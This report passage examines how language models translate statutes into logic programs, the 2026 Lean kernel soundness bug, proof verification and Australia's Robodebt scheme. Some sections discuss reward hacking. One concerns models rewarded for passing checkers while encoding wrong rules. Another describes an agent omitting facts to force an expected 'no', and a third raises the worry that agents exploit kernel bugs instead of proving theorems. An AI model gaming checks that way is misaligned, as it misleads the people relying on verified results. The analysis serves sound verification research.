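Catala can also stop when two exceptions agree. The $500,000 cap also applies to widows and widowers who sell within two years of their spouse's death. Those who sell in the year of the death can usually still file a joint return for that year, so both exceptions may cover them. According to *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs, two exceptions conflict even if they give the same result. A person would then have to decide which has priority, although the choice would not change the tax here.

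Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together. They found a bug in the official software through their work on French family benefits.

### Finding an inconsistency in section 121

Marking exceptions doesn't help if the text leaves it unclear which rule applies. Under section 121, people who have to sell early, for instance because of a new job, get a reduced cap that depends on how much of the required two years they have completed. The reduction applies to the single or the joint cap, "whichever is applicable", but for some couples the text doesn't make clear which one applies.

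In November 2025, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, encoded both readings in Prolog. In their main example, a man has owned and lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her place of work has changed. She has completed 12 of the required 24 months:

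```
Separate limits:   250,000 + (12/24 × 250,000) = 375,000
Joint limit:       12/24 × 500,000             = 250,000
```

The researchers used Prolog to vary the months for one spouse while the other fully qualified. The readings differed at every value below 24 months, and at 23 months they were still about $10,400 apart.

This replicated a finding by the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, who had identified the inconsistency with the help of Z3. An Internal Revenue Service regulation had also already settled the matter in favor of separate limits. GPT-4o wrote the first Prolog version and encoded only the separate limits, so the program had no second reading to compare them with. It made three other mistakes, such as reducing the cap for people who had completed the full two years. The team corrected these after GPT-5 compared the program with Lawsky's code.

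When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for inconsistencies, it found this one only when the prompt quoted the words "whichever is applicable". Newer models would probably do better. But a solver can compare only the readings that somebody has written down, and if a translator picks one sensible reading, the encoding doesn't show that another exists.

### Duties that people can break

A translator might turn "suppliers must not close a complaint without the customer's consent" into "if the customer has not consented, the complaint is not closed". If a supplier closes a complaint without consent, the facts contradict the rule, and a checker would report that the case is impossible when it should report a breach.

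*Deontic logic*, the logic of duties and permissions, avoids this by separating what someone must do from what happens. Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into a version that also handles exceptions. In simplified form, with O for an obligation and P for a permission, the complaint rule becomes

```
r1:  complaint(X)              ⇒  [O] not close(X)
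r2:  complaint(X), consent(X)  ⇒  [P] close(X)
r2 has priority over r1
```

If a supplier closes a complaint without the customer's consent, the obligation from r1 still holds, and the supplier has broken it. If the customer consents, r2 prevails. With an early prompt, a model wrote O instead of P in the rule about consent, which would require suppliers to close a complaint as soon as the customer consented, even if they were still working on it.

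With the improved prompts, the models labeled every obligation and permission correctly, but they often got the conditions of the rules wrong or left rules out. The best result was 36 of the 52 expert-written rules, or 69 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher.

A match with one expert's version may also be weak evidence that a translation is correct. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on only 3 percent of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 percent.

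### Five AI agents and the GDPR

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed account of how language models mistranslate legislation. The study used five agents based on language models. One of them, the drafter, receives an article of the GDPR and invents a realistic case that ends in a yes/no question. It then writes the relevant rule and lists the facts of the case.

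The rules are in Pythen, a Python-based format in which each rule has conditions and exceptions. The right to take one's data to another company, under Article 20, looks roughly like this:

```
right_to_data_portability
    ALL of:   the person has requested the data
              the data is about that person
              the processing rests on consent or a contract
              the processing is automated
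    UNLESS:   other people's rights would suffer
```

An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts. An exception defeats the rule even if all its conditions hold, and the program treats missing facts as false, as Prolog does.

Four verifier agents then each score the result from 0 to 100. One judges the case, one the format of the rule, one the logic and one the law. If the average is below the threshold of 70, the drafter tries again with their comments. A draft with three perfect scores and a zero for the law would therefore pass with an average of 75.

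Nguyen and colleagues collected 400 of the drafts that passed. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning selected 120 with clear facts and little ambiguity, and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert reviewed their decisions. The researchers don't report how many of the 120 were bad, so the error rate is unknown. Each person judged different drafts, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed.

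The study is more useful for the kinds of error it describes. In one case that the rule handles correctly, a customer of a fitness app asks for her data in a form that a competitor can read, and the company offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The rule concludes that she has a right to the data in that form, which is separate from whether the company respects that right.

A draft about a similar request wrongly made a successful identity check a condition for the data being the customer's own, so the customer's right doesn't exist until the check is complete. A company should check who is asking before it hands over data, but a customer who hasn't yet passed the check still has the right.

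The most serious error concerns Article 9. A manufacturer hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators. The service may process their health data because of the exception for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the details, including anxiety scores and medication. The draft treated the whole program as one thing, so the exception covered the personnel department too. In outline:

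```
Drafted:  if OccupationalMedicine(program)
          then Allowed(program)
Needed:   if OccupationalMedicine(organization, purpose)
          then Allowed(organization, purpose)
```

The drafted rule is valid and looks much like the text of the article. It is wrong because its vocabulary has no terms for who uses the data and why, just as PassedSomeExam had no argument for the exam.

In another case, the rule was correct, but the agents listed the wrong facts. A company plans to tick its advertising-consent box in advance, and the question is whether the new design would be legal. The agents described the *current* design, including that the box is unticked, so applying the rule to these facts would assess that design instead of the planned one.

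Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a right or duty depends on a short list of explicit conditions. It works less well for rights that allow no exceptions, for narrow exceptions, and for violations that involve a failure to act, which a list of facts can easily omit. All the bad drafts had passed the four verifiers, so more checking by similar agents may not be enough.

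### Who decides what an open-ended term covers

One approach is to have a person judge the open-ended term. The program prompts an official to decide whether the processing is necessary for occupational medicine, records the answer and works out the rest. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that words such as "reasonable" are meant to resist formalization because they leave room for context and changing social norms.

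Some evidence suggests that such standards shift. German hospitals may offer certain treatments only if they expect to provide a minimum number a year, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examined four years of these decisions. Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share still entitled to offer the treatment rose from 34 to 64 percent. The hospitals may have changed as well as the insurers, but a program that fixed a number for "substantial" at the start could have been badly wrong by the end.

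The program adds little more than a checklist when the open question is the whole dispute, as when everyone agrees on what the company did and argues only about whether it was necessary. Two officials may also answer that question differently in similar cases, and nothing in the logic would reveal the inconsistency.

Encoding precedents would make the answers more consistent. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, illustrate this with a theory by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, although people ride it for recreation. The ruling ranks danger above recreation, and later courts have to respect the ranking:

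| New case | Reason to ban it | Reason to allow it | Is it a vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | danger | recreation | yes |
| Child's tricycle | none | recreation | no |
| Ambulance | danger | emergencies | open, since no court has ranked these reasons |

Each new ruling settles more cases, so the penumbra should shrink over time. But someone must still decide which reasons are present. A scooter that can't go faster than a jogger may or may not be dangerous, so some of the uncertainty has only moved from the meaning of "vehicle" to the meaning of "danger". Courts also overturn precedents. Heydari and Leowald mention an American appeals court that relied on an earlier ruling to decide that a dredge was not a vessel. The Supreme Court later held that it was a vessel.

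Researchers have already tried to encode court rulings with a language model. In September 2026, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, took 20 rules from German decisions about the solid white line on roads. One is that drivers must not use the oncoming lane to overtake where there is such a line. A single prompt leads GPT-4.1 through four stages:

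1. It identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule is a duty, a prohibition or a permission.
2. It describes the scene, adding what the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
3. It writes the Prolog rule and a short explanation.
4. It puts everything into a standard format for review.

In simplified form, the result for this rule is

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
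    driving_on(D, L1),
    oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    solid_line_between(L1, L2),
    done_by_using(overtake(D, V), L2).
```

The prohibition is about the act of overtaking, so a driver who overtakes anyway breaks the rule without contradicting it.

The four-stage prompt translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. A prompt with 19 example translations got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a more restricted English. The four-stage prompt got four rules right that the example prompt got wrong from ordinary English, and missed one that the example prompt got right. With only 20 rules, the difference could easily be due to chance.

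The rulings also contain open-ended terms. One allows drivers to overtake if they keep a "sufficient distance" from others, and another lets them cross the line "only in exceptional cases". Zin and colleagues report that the model often turned such phrases into a named property like safe_distance, without a number. This is faithful to the text, but someone would still have to supply the number for a self-driving car.

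The remaining option is to let a model decide. It can answer at once, and it has been trained on far more case law and commentary than most officials have read. Heydari and Leowald also propose a way to make its judgments easy to inspect. In their example, five factors determine whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because it affects trade between states. The model must record whether each factor supports the regulation, opposes it or is neutral, and give a written reason, so a lawyer who disagrees can see which judgment to dispute. A program then checks that no factor is missing.

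The GDPR study shows what can happen without such reasons. In it, a customer of an online pharmacy leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. One lawful ground for using personal data is a company's "legitimate interests", unless the customer's interests outweigh them. The drafter listed as facts that the emails were necessary for these interests and that the customer's rights didn't override them. This treated an open-ended question as settled, and none of the four verifiers objected.

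*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that better search tools are unlikely to fix this, since no reference work covers what is "fair" in every situation. Different models can also translate the same law differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions. A solver then looked for cases in which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half differed in at least one case.

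One disagreement was about the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data but makes an exception connected with law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any such use by the police. Four others interpreted it as covering only data that the police had acquired lawfully, so a system could be banned under the second interpretation but allowed under the first. The European Commission and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch also disagree about the exception. Someone who asked only one model would get a definite answer and no hint of the dispute. However, the models were given only the article itself, and the Commission's guidelines might have reduced their disagreement.

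It therefore seems best to leave open-ended terms to a person in decisions about people's rights, with precedents as guidance, and to use models to find the questions that person needs to answer. Vernie and Grabmair's method does this by turning each disagreement between models into a short story that a lawyer can judge. The method can't find mistakes that the models share. For example, under EU consumer law, a contract term counts as not individually negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance. Two models wrongly treated this as the only way a term can count as not individually negotiated, and comparing those two would not have revealed the error.

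### Rewarding a model for verified law

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald also propose training models to translate law by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The model would write programs in an extension of Catala that adds duties, permissions and calculations with dates. A program would get the full reward if it is well-formed and passes a set of tests, a partial reward if it is only well-formed, and otherwise nothing. The tests would be worked examples from legal commentaries.

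In many fields, the reward has to come from people or from another model, and a capable model can learn to please the judge instead of doing the task well. Heydari and Leowald argue that their reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a program is rewarded only if the checker can certify it.

The trouble is that the checker certifies the program and not the translation. If a wrong program passes the tests, the model gets full marks for it and will write more like it. One of their own examples, German deadlines, shows how easily this can happen. When a letter starts a two-week period, the day it arrives doesn't count, and a deadline on a weekend moves to the next working day. Compare a correct program with one that wrongly counts the day of arrival:

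| Letter arrives | Correct deadline | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 1, 2026 | Monday, June 15 | Sunday, June 14, moved to Monday, June 15 |
| Wednesday, June 3, 2026 | Wednesday, June 17 | Tuesday, June 16 |

If the commentary's example is the first one, the wrong program passes. The program also satisfies the general conditions that Heydari and Leowald would have the checker prove, such as that the deadline never falls before the letter arrives. A court using this program would reject documents that arrived on the last permitted day.

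Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so a model can learn to do this without intending to. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar even without such training. When the expected answer was "no", an agent sometimes extracted no facts, which made the program return "no".

Heydari and Leowald accept that a program might encode the wrong rule, and they propose several defenses. Software can generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs, but someone still has to supply the right answers. Having lawyers read the code next to the statute would help, but they can't do this for every attempt during training. The reward would also include a score for how well a back-translation matches the source. This score can only make a reward larger or smaller, so it can't make up for failing the checker. Among programs that pass, however, the reward would still depend on the kind of judge that Heydari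 and Leowald wanted to avoid.

They also argue that the remaining risk is strictly smaller than with ordinary language models, which can also misread the law and make other mistakes. But translation can add errors of its own. In the study of nine insurance claims, most models did worse when they wrote Prolog without guidance than when they answered directly. Heydari and Leowald have not built or tested their system, so it is unknown how often training would reward wrong programs.

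Better tests would make this less likely, especially if their answers don't come from someone who shares the translator's reading of the law. Bae collected 10,901 annual statements in which Korean companies disclosed whether they were small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae wrote a rule from the law, and it agreed with 83–86 percent of the statements. Agreement rose to 89–90 percent after Bae added a transitional provision, which let companies keep their old status until March 2018 and isn't in the main text of the law.

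Bae also had four language models write versions of the rule from different selections of the law. For three of the models, the selection designed to include the right provisions had a smaller advantage when Bae measured it against the companies' statements instead of Bae's own rule. The way the comparison works explains part of this difference, but the result suggests that a model can score well by sharing the examiner's interpretation. Companies can misjudge their own status too, so a model trained on their statements would learn what companies do, which may differ from what the law requires.

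## The 2026 flaw in the Lean proof checker

A reward that depends on a checker, like the one Heydari and Leowald propose, is only as reliable as the checker, and so is every verdict in the earlier sections. In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean accepted an invalid proof about a famous problem in mathematics, and so did a second program that people use to double-check Lean.

### What a kernel is for

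Lean users write proofs with short commands such as "simplify this", and a large body of software works out the individual steps. Users can extend this software with their own programs, called metaprograms. All this software produces a *proof term*, a fully explicit record of the argument. Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program, then checks this term.

This makes most bugs in Lean harmless. If a command produces a bad step, the kernel rejects the term, and the user loses some time but doesn't end up with a false theorem.

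People still have to trust the *trusted base*, the software and assumptions that must be right for a checked result to be reliable. For a theorem in Lean, it includes the kernel, the logic and the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code. A small kernel is easier to trust because experts can read all of it and other people can write their own version from scratch.

Reading the proofs instead of relying on the checker is no longer realistic. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

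The worst kind of kernel bug is a *soundness* bug, which lets a user prove a false statement. One such proof is enough to prove every other statement, because a contradiction entails every conclusion.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

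On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof, but *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it was invalid. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves through another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one and checks the simpler one. In certain cases, the conversion dropped part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part, even if it contained a nonsensical expression.

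De Moura calls this an implementation bug. The rules of Lean's logic forbid such an expression, but the kernel's code failed to enforce them. The logic itself therefore doesn't need to change.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. An hour later, Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the part it had skipped, and they released it the same day.

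Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists a preview of Lean 4.33.0 and every version before 4.32.2 as affected, and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10. Ordinary proofs are very unlikely to have relied on the bug, because the software in front of the kernel catches the bad expression. Only a metaprogram that sends a definition straight to the kernel can bypass that check. The bug mainly endangered people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category, along with deliberate attacks.

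Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura considers this misguided, since an attacker could also tamper with the files in which Lean stores proofs. The kernel has to reject bad definitions no matter where they come from.

### Why the second kernel accepted it too

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean skipped, but an unrelated bug let the hidden expression through. The copy that accepted the proof was a week old, and nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

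Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. This matters because a second kernel protects less against deliberate exploits than against accidents. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one in a thousand accidentally bad proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a million would get past both. But someone who knows about a bug in each kernel can write a proof that exploits both.

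Kernels can also share bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the official one. Its developer derived it from the official code, so it "likely shares some implementation bugs", according to Lean's own description.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the incident shows that Lean's kernel contains too much (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). Systems such as HOL Light build complicated data types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Paulson also compares using independent checkers to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and says he knew of no case in which such a checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

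The argument about size is convincing, since the bug was in the kind of machinery that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. But the second checker, nanoda, has done better since. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

### Verified kernels

AI had made kernel bugs much easier to find. A week before the fix for Kumar's proof, Lean's developers had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). People also worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug because that was easier than writing the proof it had been asked for. As of December, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, had not seen an agent do this without being told to (Breitner, *Riemann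 con leche*, 2026).

Breitner responded with a kernel that has a proof of its own correctness. Under his supervision, Claude wrote both the kernel, called con-leche, and the proof. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided that a version of set theory is free of contradictions. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

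This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through, but only if it affected that particular proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

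Lean now comes with both of these as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The developers are also simplifying the official kernel, which partly answers Paulson's objection. But the current method can't handle the largest projects. One already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and some proposed libraries would exceed a billion.

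### Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, on which its models had spent three hours each on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Many came with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof:

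1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first with Fermat's Last Theorem. A Lean file might state it like this:

```
For all natural numbers a, b, c and n:
    if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because compiling a statement doesn't involve proving it.

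Here the mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to write a proof, since a false statement has none. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote one on purpose for the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick is roughly this, for an even number n and primes p and q:

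```
Intended:   p + q = n
Submitted:  (p + q) − n = 0
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the two lines are equivalent. But Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Using 3 for both primes therefore satisfies the second line for every even n from 6 up, which makes the "conjecture" trivial to prove. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof.

A Lean file can also correctly prove a theorem other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38, or 13 percent, have code that doesn't state the main result. OpenAI never said that the code did. The claimed result of one paper is a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

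Answering the second question can take a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean project can run any program its author put there, including one that deletes files.

### Which check catches which error

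The third question is partly about *axioms*, statements that a proof assumes without proving. Lean lets anyone add one. If someone adds the axiom that the Collatz conjecture is false, disproving the conjecture takes one line, and the kernel rightly accepts it. Lean also has the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The editor can show a theorem as proved even when it relies on another theorem whose proof is just "sorry".

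A command called "#print axioms" exposes both by listing everything a theorem assumes, directly or through other theorems. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, so any other entry needs an explanation. However, the command does not detect kernel bugs. According to Lutra Security, the bug behind Kumar's proof allows a proof of "False" that uses no axioms.

The defense against that is to recheck proofs with other kernels, which Lean's developers recommend doing through a tool called comparator. The person who wants the proof first writes a file with the statement and its definitions. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it, then confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the original file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts it. This stops a proof from passing by redefining "prime".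 But if the original file contains a mistake, comparator will check the proof against the wrong statement.

That leaves reading. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to go through the statement and every definition it depends on:

| Error | Listing axioms | Other kernels | Reading the statement and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proof or extra assumption | catches it | miss it | misses it |
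| Proof that exploits a bug in one kernel | misses it | catch it, if they don't have a matching bug | misses it |
| Statement that is too easy, like Karazoupis's | misses it | miss it | can catch it |

The reading can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions in the statement take up about 5,600 lines, many of them AI-written, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that let too many groups onto the list, because that would have made the theorem easier to prove.

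Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. A language model wrote the site. All the kernels accepted all 26 files, but AI agents that compared the site's pages with the files found thirteen statements that go beyond what the files prove. The agents also listed twenty smaller problems for later. Two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean.

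### More kernels for software and law

If the statement about a sorting program allows an empty list as output, all of Lean's kernels will accept the proof. They will also accept a proof about machine code that uses a wrong model of the processor, since the model is part of the theorem. Extra kernels don't address this problem, but tools such as claimcheck do, by comparing a specification with the requirement.

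Software also has a larger trusted base than mathematics because it has to run. For instance, no kernel checks the C++ code that lean-zip depends on. Fuzzing exposed the memory bug in that code during an experiment with 105 million runs, described in kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. A second checker might be more useful for Dafny, which Vempaty and colleagues used for their verified programs, because slides from Lean describe its trusted base as "vast".

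Most of the legal reasoning systems in this report use solvers or logic programs. Running two different solvers on an airline's refund policy would take little effort and could expose a bug in one of them. But if the translation leaves out the exception for passengers who were denied boarding, both solvers will return the wrong result that those passengers are not owed a refund.

Verifying a conclusion also doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in English. The Lean proof alone can establish the theorem. But an official who refuses a benefit usually has to give reasons, and a language model could write reasons that differ from the derivation the solver checked.

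When mathematicians misstate a theorem, it often becomes false, and they notice the mistake when the proof fails. Translators of law lack this check because a legislature can set a tax threshold at any figure. If a translator writes $25,000 where the statute has $250,000, the rules may still be consistent, and every solver will apply the wrong figure without reporting an error.

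## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the right to contest an automated decision

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a benefits system with a mistake of this kind in its rules. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and demanded repayment from those the government appeared to have overpaid. It used no language model. Its central calculation was a simple division, which the software performed correctly, but the law required a different calculation.

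### Fortnightly income and averaged income

From July 2010, Australian law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight (two weeks), as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains. Someone with irregular work could therefore be entitled to a different amount every fortnight, and recipients had to report their earnings on the same schedule. The tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often the whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly:

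```
Law:     for every fortnight f, Income(f) = what the person earned in f
System:  for every fortnight f, Income(f) = income for the year / 26
```

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were different.)

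| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Other 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due under the law | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to the system | none claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. Mia reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

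The mistake is easy to miss in testing because averaging preserves the total for the year and gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The result also depends on the dates in the tax record. If Mia's employer had reported that her job ended halfway through the year, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

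### Silence as evidence of a debt

When the two sets of figures disagreed, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If the reply didn't explain the difference, or if no reply came, the system assumed that the person had earned the money in equal fortnightly amounts. As a logic program, this would be roughly

```
income(P, F, Total / 26) :-
    yearly_income(P, Total),
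    not explained(P, F).
```

As in the airline rules, "not" means only that the program has no evidence. Such default rules are fine in general, and many laws contain them, but the Social Security Act didn't contain this one. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. So averaging could support a debt if there was also evidence of steady earnings, but Robodebt assumed steady earnings unless the recipient disproved them.

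This reversed the burden of proof. Previously, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers, according to inquiry text reposted by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to contradict the tax figure or face a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty, which for Mia would be another A$585. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and many people had trouble finding payslips and bank statements that old. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters also didn't explain the basis of the debts, so recipients couldn't tell whether the debts were wrong or unlawful.

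The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking their tax refunds or using private debt collectors.

### Lawyers found the mistake before the scheme began

A round-trip check would probably have flagged the averaging rule, since an English description of it differs from the Act. But the government already knew about the difference. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the official inquiry's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned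 averaging. Cabinet approved the proposal, which stated that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" and that no legislation was necessary.

By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears appeals against such decisions had ruled about 29 times that averaging was not a valid basis for a debt. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

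In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later, the government conceded a test case, and in 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. A class action was settled for A$112 million in 2021.

The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. It found that averaging didn't comply with the Act and often gave inaccurate results, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The documents it made public led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to this. In June 2026, the court set aside the first settlement and approved a second, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. SBS News' *Robodebt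 victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

If an agency in the European Union had run Robodebt, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably have applied. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, no matter how simple the program is. It allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorizes them and provides suitable safeguards.

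A benefits agency would normally rely on the third exception, authorization by law. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. In a 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice indicated that laws authorizing automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

That ruling was about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agency probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever a solver returns.

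Under Article 15, people can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the court considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people can't follow either one. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that considers its method a trade secret has to submit it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

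A formal derivation would meet part of this standard very well because it records the rules the program used. A language model's explanation of its answer, by contrast, may not match how it reached that answer. A printout of Prolog would fail for the same reason as the formula, but software could turn the derivation into a short letter. The solver could also produce the comparison the court suggested by changing one fact and running again. Mia's letter might then add that she would owe nothing if the tax record showed her job ending in December.

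If a language model had extracted the facts, the letter would also need to identify the document and passage each one came from. Otherwise, it would explain only the reasoning from those facts to the decision.

### The EU AI Act and systems that reclaim benefits

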